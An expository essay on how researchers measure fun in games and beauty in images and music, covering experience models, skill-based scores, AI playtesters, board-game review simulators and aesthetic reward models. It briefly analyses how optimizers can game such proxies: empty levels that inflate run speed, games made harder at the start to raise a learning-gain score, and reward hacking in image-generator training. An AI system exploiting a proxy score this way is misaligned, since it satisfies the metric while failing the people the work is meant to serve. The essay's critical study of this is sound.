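Ludi gives a game the same score for every player. Shaker points out in *Towards Player-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2012) that players see the same game differently depending on their personality, skill, style of play and culture. Georgios Yannakakis and Togelius proposed in *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2011) building a model of how players experience a game and using it to search for levels that produce a desired experience. The formula then estimates the player's own report instead of something supposed to cause fun.

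The standard example is a copy of *Super Mario Bros.* that generates its own levels. Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis described it in *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros* (2009), which used data from 480 game sessions. People played pairs of levels and said which was more fun, which was more challenging and which was more frustrating. The software recorded features of each level, such as the number and width of the gaps, and of how the person played, such as how often they jumped or died. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. Training adjusted the weights until the level people had chosen tended to get the higher total, much as a reward model learns from comparisons.

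The model predicted which level people found more frustrating in about 89 percent of pairs, more challenging in about 78 percent, and more fun in 69 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that predicting fun needed a more complex model than a weighted sum. Fun may also show less in the way people play. A frustrated player dies repeatedly in the same gap, but a player who jumps back and forth on a platform may be enjoying the movement or lost.

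This approach comes closer to measuring fun than the others do because the model is trained on people's answers, but its features are only correlated with fun. If people who enjoy a level run through it quickly, the model will learn to give fast runs a high score, and a generator could then make levels flat and empty so that everyone runs fast. The model also uses data about how a person played the level, which doesn't exist for a new level. To score one for a particular person, the generator has to guess how that person will play it, perhaps from how they played earlier levels.

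### Games that reward skill

Another group of formulas scores a game without asking people about it, by checking whether stronger players beat weaker ones. If skill makes no difference, players have nothing to master. *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) mentions systems from 2017 and 2024 that measure a game's depth by a strong program's win rate against a weak one.

*MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the rules of small video games. A language model writes code for game mechanics, such as summoning allies or breaking walls, and a quality-diversity search keeps the best mechanic of each type and level of complexity. A mechanic does nothing by itself, so MORTAR tests it by building whole games around it, adding one mechanic at a time. About 17 percent of the games it generated worked.

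Five artificial players then try each game. Three of them look ahead by simulating possible moves, with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 simulations. A fourth moves at random, and the last does nothing. They should finish in that order. The score is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (p(p − 1)/2).

Here p is the number of players, C is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order, and D is the number that finish in the reverse order. Five players make ten pairs. In a game called *AllyCraft*, the player that did nothing beat the one that moved at random, because careless moves lost points. The other nine pairs finished as expected, so τ was (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

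MORTAR measures a mechanic's contribution by comparing games with and without it. If adding allies to a game raises τ from 0.2 to 0.6, the allies contributed 0.4 in that case. The program averages these contributions over the combinations it has built, and the search favors mechanics with the highest averages.

Nasir and colleagues asked ten people to play six of the games in three pairs and say which game in each pair was more fun. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

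| Games compared | τ | Votes for "fun to play" |
|---|---|---|
| *TreasureHunt* and *HuntBreakout* | 0.4 and 0.5 | 1 and 7 |
| *AllyCraft* and *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 and 0.3 | 6 and 3 |
| *MagneticProwess* and *HeroHunt* | 0.6 and 0.3 | 4 and 5 |

The game with the higher τ won the first two comparisons and narrowly lost the third. When Nasir and colleagues combined fun with the other questions, such as novelty and frustration, the third result was less close, with 10 points for *MagneticProwess* and 16 for *HeroHunt*. They see a general correlation with τ, but coin flips would pick at least two of three winners correctly half the time, so the study can't show whether τ predicts fun. The size of the difference in τ didn't predict the size of the majority either, since the smallest difference came with the largest majority.

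The connection between rewarding skill and fun may not be close. A race to multiply six-digit numbers would rank people almost perfectly by skill, but few would play it for fun. Roulette rewards no skill, and people love it. Koster regards gambling as a special case, in which a flaw in how the brain estimates probability makes chance feel like a problem one could solve. That may be right, but roulette players are still having fun. Rewarding skill probably helps make games fun when people play them to improve, but τ measures only whether better players win, not whether a player can get better or would enjoy doing so.

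### Revising games so that practice pays off

PlayCraft, which Cheng published in November 2026, measures improvement directly. It starts with a working game, which one AI agent plays and another revises. Earlier systems used search programs or networks trained on a single game as players, and these may find strategies that people wouldn't. PlayCraft's player is a general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which sees only the screen and uses the same controls as a person.

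The agent plays ten rounds of up to 60 seconds each. Every second, the game pauses while the agent looks at the latest five frames and plans its actions for the next second. After each round, it writes a report on what it tried, what was unclear and what it learned, and uses those lessons in the next round. The second agent, the crafter, reads the reports and estimates how a beginner, an intermediate player and an expert would do. A beginner should get 10 to 30 percent of the expert's result, and an intermediate player 50 to 70 percent. The crafter looks for reasons the game misses these targets, proposes changes and rewrites the code. PlayCraft repeats the whole process three times.

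In *Drone Delivery*, for example, the agent quickly settled on a safe route and had little left to learn. The crafter added wind at higher altitudes, but the agent found calm air along the streets. The crafter then limited the calm air to areas behind individual buildings. Finally, it let the drone carry its momentum into the wind and added bonuses for saving battery power. Players could now learn to build up speed in the calm areas and coast across the windy gaps.

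To test the result, Cheng had new agents play the original and revised versions of ten games. Five were copies of classics such as *Snake* and *Breakout*, and five were 3D games made from written requests. The main measure is learning gain:

gain = 100 × (average of rounds 8 to 10 − average of rounds 1 to 3).

The formula first divides each result by the best result any agent achieved in that version of the game. An agent that averages 0.35 in its first three rounds and 0.70 in its last three gains 35 points. Cheng also fitted a straight line through all ten rounds, which gave broadly similar results.

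Cheng compared PlayCraft with two other ways of revising the same games. In one, the crafter only analyzed the code. In the other, it used evidence from programs that read the game's internal data and didn't learn between rounds. The averages across the ten games were as follows.

| Strength of the test players | Original games | Code analysis | Programmed players | PlayCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
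| Low | 11.0 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| High | 12.4 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

With the strongest players, eight of the ten games improved, and the average gain nearly tripled. *Pac-Man* fell from 22.6 to 3.1, and *Robotic Arm*, in which players move cans onto a platform, fell from 47.2 to 20.2. *Robotic Arm* had been the best of the original games by this measure because agents learned a reliable routine and got faster at it. The crafter made the arm's wrist sway under load, varied where the cans started and made the platform rotate. Agents still learned good techniques, but they kept dropping cans and missing grips even after fast runs, so their later scores were inconsistent.

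The medium and strong test players used the same model as the agent whose reports had guided the revisions. The weak ones used a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and for them the average gain rose by only 2.7 points. Cheng attributes this to more capable players discovering and carrying out better strategies. But PlayCraft may also have fitted the games to how one model plays, in which case other players, including people, would benefit less. Testing the games with an equally strong model from another company would help separate these explanations.

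One weakness of the formula is that a game can get a higher gain by making players do worse at the start, as well as by letting them do better at the end. In *Archery Hunting*, agents playing the other two methods' versions often completed the hunt early on. In PlayCraft's version, targets hid behind cover, and agents often missed, searched for a long time and failed to finish their first hunts, which left them more room to improve. The agents had to keep playing, but a person might enjoy the challenge or give up in the second minute.

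A single lucky result can also shrink the gain. If an agent improves from 10 points to 20 and no agent scores higher, the gain is 50. If any agent scores 100 even once, the same improvement gives a gain of only 10. Ten one-minute rounds are also a poor test of a game that takes an evening to appreciate.

No people played the games in the experiment. Cheng states that PlayCraft assumes agents play and learn as people do, which "remains unverified". The assumption affects the failures as well as the successes, since a person might prefer the rotating platform in *Robotic Arm* to the reliable routine it replaced. Even if agents and people learned alike, learning gain would measure only one probable cause of fun. Brändle and colleagues found that people also care about success and about getting the difficulty they expected, and a game that is very hard in its first few minutes may offer neither.

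## AI players as substitutes for human playtesters

PlayCraft revised games according to reports from an artificial playtester, an AI system that plays or reads a game and reports on it in place of a human player. PlayCraft did not check whether people would have agreed with the reports. An artificial playtester is available at any hour and can try every new version. Developers may want it to predict how hard a level is, whether people will keep playing, or how much they will enjoy the game. A system that predicts difficulty well may be no use for predicting enjoyment.

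### What an artificial playtester does

In *Movie2Game-Bench*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models turn 22 films into browser games, then had three models play the games. Like PlayCraft's agent, each AI player sees only the screen, uses the same controls as a person and plans its moves while the game is paused. Each session is limited to 400 steps and three hours, and ends early after 20 steps in a row without progress. The player can refer only to its latest eight steps and a short set of notes.

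After the session, the AI player writes a report and rates up to 24 aspects of the game from 1 to 5, such as controls, pacing, characters and recovery from failure. It must cite at least one step from its session for each rating. It also answers questions about overall enjoyment, desire to continue or replay, who might like the game and what single change would improve it.

Other artificial playtesters predict what people would think of a board game by reading its rules instead of playing it, much as an LLM judge reads a story. This is faster and doesn't require a working version of the game, but the system has to infer from the rules what would happen during play.

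Either kind of report can be useful even if the model feels nothing, since a model that is never bored might still predict accurately when people will be. But a model's complaint about boredom, however fluent, isn't evidence that players will be bored until someone has compared the model's reports with people's.

### Difficulty and staying

Difficulty is the easiest of the three to check, because a studio can count how many people pass each level. In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on records of people playing *Candy Crush Saga* and its sequel to pick the moves a person would make. The network's results on new levels predicted difficulty for people better than the results of a program that searched through possible moves, and the network needed far less computing time.

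An artificial player can be better or worse than people at a game and still help predict how often they will pass a level, as long as the same levels are hard for both. Suppose it passes 80 percent of its attempts at a level that people pass 40 percent of the time, and 60 percent at a level that people pass 20 percent of the time. If other levels follow the same pattern, subtracting 40 points from its pass rate gives theirs.

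In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (2021), Roohi and colleagues predicted how many people would pass each level of a mobile puzzle game and how many would stop playing. They found that an AI player's best attempts could predict people's behavior better than its average ones.

Predicting whether people will quit a game is less direct than predicting how difficult they will find it. An AI player doesn't quit for the reasons people do, such as having something else to do. Instead, a formula fitted to past data on when people quit makes the prediction from measures of the AI's play, such as how often it failed. This can work for the next few hundred levels of the same puzzle game, but it may miss a level that people abandon for a new reason, such as a tiresome story. Even an accurate prediction of who keeps playing wouldn't show whether they were enjoying themselves.

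An artificial player can also be misleading when its skill differs greatly from that of human players. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to balance a game between an empire and a group of nomads. Three of the researchers played the balanced version and won 55 of 60 games against a small model and 48 of 60 against a somewhat larger one. If one side had a strong tactic that only people could carry out, the game could be fair between these models but unfair between people. In games between people, one side won 32 of 60, or 53 percent, which is consistent with a fair game, but with so few games the true figure could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this skill gap may already have closed.

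### Predicting fun from the rules

Too much skill also causes problems. Collins and colleagues had people judge the fun of 121 new board games without playing them, and also asked people who would win each game. Over 450 people took part in total, and language models answered the same questions 20 times per game. The researchers compared the average answers using R², which is 1 if one set of answers accounts for all the variation in the other and 0 if it accounts for none.

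The question about winning has a right answer, at least under perfect play, which Collins and colleagues could estimate for 78 of the games. People's predictions matched those answers with an R² of 0.62. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.50, its successor o3 scored 0.71, and GPT-5 scored 0.82. The predictions also came closer to people's from o1 to o3, but moved away again with GPT-5 because it was better than people at working out who should win.

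For example, in one game on a four-by-four board, three in a row wins, but the first player can't win with a diagonal row. People rated the first player's chances at −0.08 on average, or about even, on a scale from −1 (sure to lose) to 1 (sure to win). GPT-5's rating was −0.26 on its lowest reasoning setting, 0.69 on the medium setting and 1.00 on the highest. A designer who wants to know whether beginners will find this game fair would therefore be better off using the lowest setting than the highest. Across all the games, though, the setting made little difference to how well GPT-5 matched people.

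The results for fun were less regular. Models that answered with just a number matched people's ratings poorly, and models that reasoned first generally did better. Otherwise, more advanced models did not consistently match people's ratings more closely. The results may not apply to current models, because the newest model in the study, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. Still, they show that developers can't assume a model that reasons better will also judge fun better.

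The models' written reasoning may help explain what went wrong. When judging fun, DeepSeek-R1 compared the game with a familiar one in 98.5 percent of its answers but imagined specific moves in only 10.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 40.9 percent. The models also generally reasoned at far less length about fun than about who would win, even though fun is the vaguer question. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the answers.

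In one answer, a comparison to Connect 4 misled DeepSeek-R1. The game had a board four squares high and nine wide, and a player won by getting four in a row. Players could use any empty square, but the model began to reason as if pieces stacked up in columns. It concluded that the board was too low for tall stacks and rated the game 38 out of 100. Collins and colleagues present this as a case of underestimating the fun.

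### Imagining a few beginners' games

A companion study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tried to explain how people make these judgments. Its program, the Intuitive Gamer, simulates a new game roughly as a beginner might imagine it going. The program plays against itself a few times, looking only one move ahead. It rates each possible move by how much the move advances the player's own row and blocks the opponent's, then picks one partly at random, favoring higher-rated moves.

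The program predicted people's answers about who would win with an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a version that looked about five moves ahead and 0.47 for random play. It also best matched the moves people made when they first played some of the games. An AI that stands in for beginners in playtests should therefore probably play like a beginner.

To predict fun, the researchers took three measurements from the imagined games. Balance is high when either player could win and a draw is unlikely. The reward for thinking is how much better the Intuitive Gamer does than a player who moves at random, an idea close to the skill scores used to evaluate generated games. Length counts the moves, and people prefer games that are neither too short nor too long. The formula is

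expected fun = a + b × balance + c × reward for thinking + d × length + e × length²,

where fitting the formula to people's ratings sets the values of a to e. The squared term lets expected fun rise with length and then fall.

This simple formula reached an R² of 0.57. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the raters in half and compared the two halves' averages, which gave an R² of 0.60. The formula therefore predicted the ratings almost as well as one group of about ten people predicted another's. It could still improve, because both groups' averages contain random error. A perfect prediction would add no error, so its R² could reach about 0.77, the square root of 0.60.

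The formula learned from people's fun ratings and the language models in the other study did not, so the result doesn't show that the formula is better than the models. The result also applies to only one family of games, in which players place pieces on a grid to make rows. Three measurements would hardly be enough for a game with a story. Even within this family, the game people expected to be the most fun was an odd one, played on a five-by-five board, in which a player who makes three in a row loses.

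These ratings describe how much fun people expected, but there is some evidence that expected fun affects what people do. When 302 people played some of the games, they could offer each other a draw, and opponents turned down 59 of 142 offers. People were somewhat more willing to play on from a weak position if raters had expected the game to be fun, though this was an exploratory analysis of a small number of decisions.

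### A simulator trained on reviews

A user simulator learns to predict how a particular audience will react from what real users have said, whereas a general language model has to guess. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for board games. They collected 1,727 rulebooks and 1.8 million reviews with ratings, and kept the roughly 150,000 reviews that best explained how the rules had led to the player's experience.

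Grouping similar reviews produced five types of player. System Purists care about balance and strategy, Social Lubricators want a lively party, Narrative Architects enjoy an immersive story, Thrill Seekers like high risks with high rewards, and Efficiency Essentialists dislike games that feel like work. The types can rate the same game very differently. Social Lubricators gave the party game *Unspeakable Words* an average of 6.9 out of 10, while System Purists gave it 2.9.

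Even a detailed review seldom explains every step from a rule to a feeling, so Li and colleagues used a large language model to fill in the steps, following Hunicke and colleagues' scheme of mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. For example, a rule that lets players secretly swap roles (mechanics) may lead to wild accusations (dynamics) that people find hilarious (aesthetics). Another model discarded explanations that contradicted the reviewer's rating. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to read a rulebook and a description of a player type, work through the steps, and write a rating and review.

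Li and colleagues tested the simulator, MeepleLM, on 207 games that were not in its training data, generating 100 reviews of each. They measured the average error in its ratings and how well it reproduced the spread of real ratings. Suppose half of all players give a game 4 and the other half give it 8. A simulator that always predicts 6 gets the average right but matches no player's rating. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. In this example, it is 2 points. They also used Kendall's τ to check whether the simulator put the games in the right order.

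| Simulator | Average error | Distance between spreads | τ for ranking games |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| MeepleLM without the rulebook | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.05 |

MeepleLM reproduced the spread of ratings far better than GPT-5.1, whose predictions clustered around the average rating, but it was barely better at ranking games. Leaving ties aside, its τ of 0.28 means it put 64 percent of pairs of games in the right order, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.1 and 50 percent for guessing. Those pairs included some of the best and worst games on the market. Two versions of the same game would usually be much closer in quality, and so harder to rank.

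The version of MeepleLM without the rulebook couldn't rank games at all, yet its average error and distance were both smaller than GPT-5.1's. Part of MeepleLM's advantage must therefore come from having learned how reviewers use the scale in general, such as how often they give a 3 or a 9. The rulebook also helped, cutting the distance from 0.55 to 0.22.

For the test, Li and colleagues matched each game's mix of simulated player types to its real reviewers, which a designer can't do for an unpublished game. If a party game ends up mainly with System Purists, its ratings will be much lower than expected. Reviewers are also an unusual audience, since most people who play a board game never write about it.

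Familiar games might also have been easier, because the underlying models could have seen discussions of them. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the newest games, from 2024 and 2025, hardly changed the results. But those were only about a sixth of the games, so removing them was unlikely to change the average much. Separate results for the new games would have been a better check.

Besides using MeepleLM for ranking, a designer might use it to learn what different players would object to, and the results for that use are promising. As judged by a language model, MeepleLM's reviews covered about 70 percent of the distinct opinions in the real reviews, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.1's. Ten people also compared reviews from the two systems without knowing which was which. They preferred MeepleLM's about three-quarters of the time, partly because those reviews sounded less like marketing.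 However, the study didn't test whether acting on the objections would make a game better, and people can't easily tell whether a review of a game they have never played is accurate.

MeepleLM also works only from text, so it can't respond to the artwork or to how the pieces feel in the hand. *PREFER* (October 2026) adopts MeepleLM's idea of player types but relates models' evaluations to the gameplay the models produce. It separately compares the models' judgments of particular aspects of the experience, their overall ratings and their rankings, which is sensible because MeepleLM's success with the spread of ratings did little to help it rank games.

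### AI players and people on the same games

In November 2026, Xie and colleagues reported a direct comparison between AI players and people. Ten people played 100 of the games based on films, one person per game, and rated them on the same 24 items as the AI players without seeing the AI scores. Xie and colleagues converted each person's average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with the average from the three AI players. The correlation was 0.60, and the AI scores were 11.1 points higher on average (47.7 against 36.6).

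The three AI players differed considerably:

| AI player | Correlation with people | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 | +1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.53 | +11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.61 | +20.6 |

The AI player that gave the highest scores was the best at ranking the games, and the one whose average score was closest to people's was the worst. Inflated scores do no harm if a developer only wants to know which of two games is better, but they would matter to a studio that planned to release a game once its score reached 50. The studio could subtract a fixed amount, but the right amount depends on which part of the game is being scored. The AI players scored the controls and introduction 3.7 points higher than people did, and content and presentation 14.2 points higher.

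The correlation of 0.60 is hard to judge because no two people played the same game. If two people's scores for the same game would have a correlation of 0.36, a perfect prediction of the average person's score would have a correlation of 0.60 (the square root of 0.36) with a single person's score. In that case, the AI players did as well as possible. If two people's scores would have a correlation of 0.81, the maximum is 0.90, and the AI players fell well short. Having a second person play each game would settle this.

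The games also varied a lot in quality, because 13 models of very different ability made them. That makes a high correlation easier to get, since an AI player gets much of it by noticing which games barely work. All three AI players were among the models that made the games, so they may have favored their own games or similar ones.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about fun. People and AI players both answered a question about overall enjoyment, but Xie and colleagues left it out of the total. The 0.60 therefore describes agreement on an average score for things like clear goals, stable software and well-drawn characters. These affect enjoyment, but a game can do well on most of them and still be dull.

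### Sound complaints and unsound cures

An AI playtester's comments can be useful even if its scores aren't, because a designer can check each comment. In *AI playtesters*, Welty (2026) describes developing a strategy game about rival realms, in which players learn about events only through letters, spies and rumors. Language models play the rulers, with the same view and controls as a person, and leave notes about what was fun and what was a chore. Ten playtests in four days produced hundreds of notes.

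Nearly all of them asked for more automation. One ruler complained that hauling timber every day was "homework, and I'd quit over it". Welty added standing routes to do the hauling, and the next complaint was that each route needed a steward and people were scarce. Welty then removed the buildings and pooled each realm's goods. After that, a ruler wanted a production queue, because the baker sat idle after finishing a job.

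Welty came to treat the AI players' complaint separately from the fix they proposed. Workers did sit idle, and Welty thinks a person would mind too. But when three of the four rulers reported it, the underlying problem was that too much time passed between turns, which shorter gaps could fix without a queue. Automating everything would have ruined the game, because a ruler who promises ten sacks of grain has to remember to send them, and forgetting or refusing is part of the diplomacy. Welty therefore decided that a job may stop automatically but never start automatically, which ruled out half of what the AI players had asked for.

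The AI players' scores followed the same pattern, rising only when Welty removed machinery and never when Welty added the tools the players had requested. A developer who carried out every suggestion would have added a lot of machinery without raising even the AI players' own ratings.

Some of the bias came from the set-up. The prompt asked what got in the way, which invites requests for tools, and one of the four characters the models played was a fan of *Factorio*, a game about building automated factories. Welty suggests asking about drama instead, such as what tempted a ruler to break a promise. Human playtesters suggest bad fixes too, so the habit may not be unique to AI. But the AI rulers kept playing however much they complained or threatened to quit, whereas a person fed up with hauling timber can really leave, and the designer learns something from that.

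The AI players were most useful when they found a clear error. One ruler, whose forgemaster had been secretly kidnapped, noticed that the menu for planning kidnappings listed the victim under the realm responsible, which revealed who had done it. Welty fixed the leak immediately. Anyone could confirm that fault in the rules by opening the menu, but Welty has not yet held a playtest with people, so whether the game is fun remains unknown. Welty expects people to write fewer notes than the AI players. No language model has ever asked to kidnap somebody just to see what happens, but Welty expects at least one person to do so.

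## Reward models of beauty in images and music

People can say in seconds which of two pictures looks better, while it can take them hours to find out whether a strategy game stays fun. Researchers have therefore collected millions of judgments of images and trained reward models to predict them. Developers use the models' scores to select training images, pick the best of several outputs and train image generators. Music takes longer to judge than images, and there is much less public data on which music people prefer.

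### From judgments to a score

Building such a model requires choosing who judges the images, what to ask them, what the network takes as input and what number it returns. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded the nonprofit LAION, made nearly all these choices for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which he built alone, according to Taylor, Agnew and colleagues in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). A network called CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers describing its content. A much smaller network uses that list to predict how much people would say they like the image, from 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't receive the user's request, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a bus.

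Later models also use the prompt as an input. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a data company and trained them with written guidelines. The annotators saw several images for each prompt, rated each image on its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the images by preference. Their rankings for 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs. The network is trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss to give each combination of prompt and image a single score.

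*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained PickScore on the choices of people making images for themselves. In its web app, a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. The training set had 583,747 of these judgments from 4,375 users. Like CLIP, PickScore turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. In CLIP, a high total means that the image fits the text. Training on users' choices changes the lists so that the images people pick get higher totals.

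The Human Preference Score, or HPS, began with about 25,000 choices by users. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) increased this to 798,090, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) to 1.17 million. Annotators for HPSv3 first had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each pair, weighing detail, artistry and other qualities together. Their instructions were not to judge an image only by how well it matched the text. For training, Ma and colleagues kept the pairs with very high agreement and added choices by users of the image generator Midjourney and parts of the older data sets.

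HPSv3 passes the prompt and the image through Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both text and pictures, and returns a bell curve of possible scores for the image. Suppose one image's most likely score is 2 points higher than another's. If both scores had a standard deviation of zero, HPSv3 would predict an 88 percent chance that people prefer the first image. If both have a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73 percent, so a person choosing the second image changes the model less during training.

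### How well the scores predict people's choices

Ma and colleagues compared the models on held-out choices from four data sets. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly.

| Choices from | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward data | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic data | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
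| HPSv2 data | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPSv3 data | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

Several of the Pick-a-Pic figures match those in Kirstain and colleagues' own paper, which gives half a point when either the user's choice or the model's prediction, but not both, is a tie. Guessing scores 56.8 percent under this rule, the same as the LAION predictor. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because human experts scored only 68.0 percent. But those experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had in mind. With 500 test examples, PickScore's lead of 2.5 points could also be luck. The experts' low score is more informative, because it shows that even people who see the same prompt and images often can't tell which image the user preferred.

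HPSv3 is the most accurate of these five models on all four data sets, partly because it trained on choices from all four sources. MPS, another model in the comparison, did slightly better on ImageReward's data, with 67.5 percent. Ma and colleagues also trained the same network on one older data set at a time. After training on Pick-a-Pic, it predicted 70.6 percent of Pick-a-Pic's choices but only 61.0 percent of ImageReward's. After training on ImageReward's data, it predicted 65.5 percent of ImageReward's choices and 64.4 percent of Pick-a-Pic's. Since the network was the same, the differences must come from the data, including who made the choices, what they were asked and which images they saw.

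Keeping only pairs that nearly everyone agrees on removes careless answers, but also real differences in taste. HPSv3 still returns a score for images that would split people evenly.

A score can be useful even if it often mispredicts individual choices. When Kirstain and colleagues generated many versions of an image and kept the version with the highest PickScore, human raters preferred that version to the generator's ordinary output about 71 percent of the time.

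### What image generators use

LAION used its predictor to select about 1.2 billion images from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI used them to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. According to Taylor and colleagues, developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data. In its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stability AI mentions synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data" but doesn't name the filter.

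Researchers who publish training methods usually name their rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the visual artifacts that such training can cause, lists several of these rewards. DanceGRPO, a method from ByteDance, uses an updated HPSv2 and CLIP's measure of how well an image fits its prompt. Flow-GRPO uses PickScore and a test of whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement.

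The Krea team instead trained FLUX.1 Krea, an open model, to its own taste. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's argument that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise that pleases nobody. All these disclosures concern open models and published research, so they are weak evidence about what the leading commercial generators use.

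### Preferences for music

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences from users of MusicLM, Google's system for generating music from text. Users typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy. They had no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers discarded choices by people who hadn't listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

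The music reward model started as a copy of MusicLM, because a model trained from scratch predicted people's choices no better than chance. It got 60 percent of 15,000 held-out choices right. On 156 pairs, members of the research team also agreed with users 60 percent of the time. In an earlier project on text summaries, agreement was 73 to 77 percent.

The reward model did as well as a human listener, but a better model may be possible. Suppose the team members are like other users, so any two listeners agree on 60 percent of pairs of clips. If every pair divides listeners to the same degree, about 72 percent prefer one clip and 28 percent the other, since 0.72² + 0.28² is about 0.6. A model that always picked the majority's favorite would then be right about 72 percent of the time. But if listeners are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model can be right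 more than 60 percent of the time.

Cideron and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of MusicLM. MusicRL-R learned from scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the prompt. MusicRL-U learned from the reward model of users' preferences. MusicRL-RU learned from the two scores first and users' preferences afterward. Raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison. Leaving ties aside, they preferred MusicRL-R to the original MusicLM in 83 percent of comparisons, MusicRL-U in 74 percent and MusicRL-RU in 87 percent. They also preferred MusicRL-RU to MusicRL-R in 66 percent, so training on users' preferences probably added something that the two scores didn't measure.

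However, these raters were not the users whose choices had trained the system. They also had to consider criteria including sound quality and match with the prompt, whereas users could choose for any reason. In the tests, experienced listeners liked the new versions better, but Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the improvement from the users' point of view.

The researchers also looked at what influenced users' choices. Users chose the clip that an automatic measure rated as the better match for their prompt 51.6 percent of the time, and the clip with the higher predicted sound quality 53.3 percent of the time. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers hid the prompt from it, but fell to about 56 percent when they gave it only three to five seconds of each clip. A few seconds should be enough to notice poor sound, so users were probably also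 responding to how the music developed.

Later work also suggests that the music itself matters more to listeners than how well it matches the prompt. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) analyzed choices from Music Arena, where each person gives one overall preference between two clips. Predicted musicality explained those choices far better than predicted match with the instructions, though both predictions came from a reward model.

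Public data has also improved. MusicRL's preference data is private, according to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025). *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) published 15,000 comparisons of songs from 12 models, made by 2,500 people. *TuneJury* (2026) trained a reward model on about 17,500 human-labeled items from four open sources. The model came within one or two percentage points of the leading models at predicting which of two clips people preferred.

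### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the LAION predictor. About 60 percent of its 428,632 training images came from DPChallenge, an English-language website for photography contests, and had about 210 votes each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated images that 294 enthusiasts had rated through a chat bot in 2022. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87 percent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the last 6 percent, which LAION collected to help the predictor judge images containing text. Most of the images from outside DPChallenge were rated by only one person.

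The contest voters also scored each photograph as an entry on a theme, such as skyscapes, while the predictor is supposed to estimate how much people like a photograph in general. Photographs in contests about unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores, so the predictor may give frightening pictures low scores even when they are good. Voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the training data kept only each photograph's average score.

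Schuhmann chose the type of network by looking at the results and chose the mix of data by personal taste. But Schuhmann presented the predictor as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

To find out what the predictor favors, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, which researchers often treat as the threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic collections. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached the threshold, so the results can't fully separate a preference for certain cultures from a preference for flat, realistic pictures.

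That problem is smaller in the other collection they tested, 81,444 mostly Western artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits did best. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Picasso's 762 did, and none of Dalí's 479. Ma and colleagues had separately found that the predictor strongly favored oil paintings. They trained a new version on 20,000 images and used it to select photographs for HPSv3's data.

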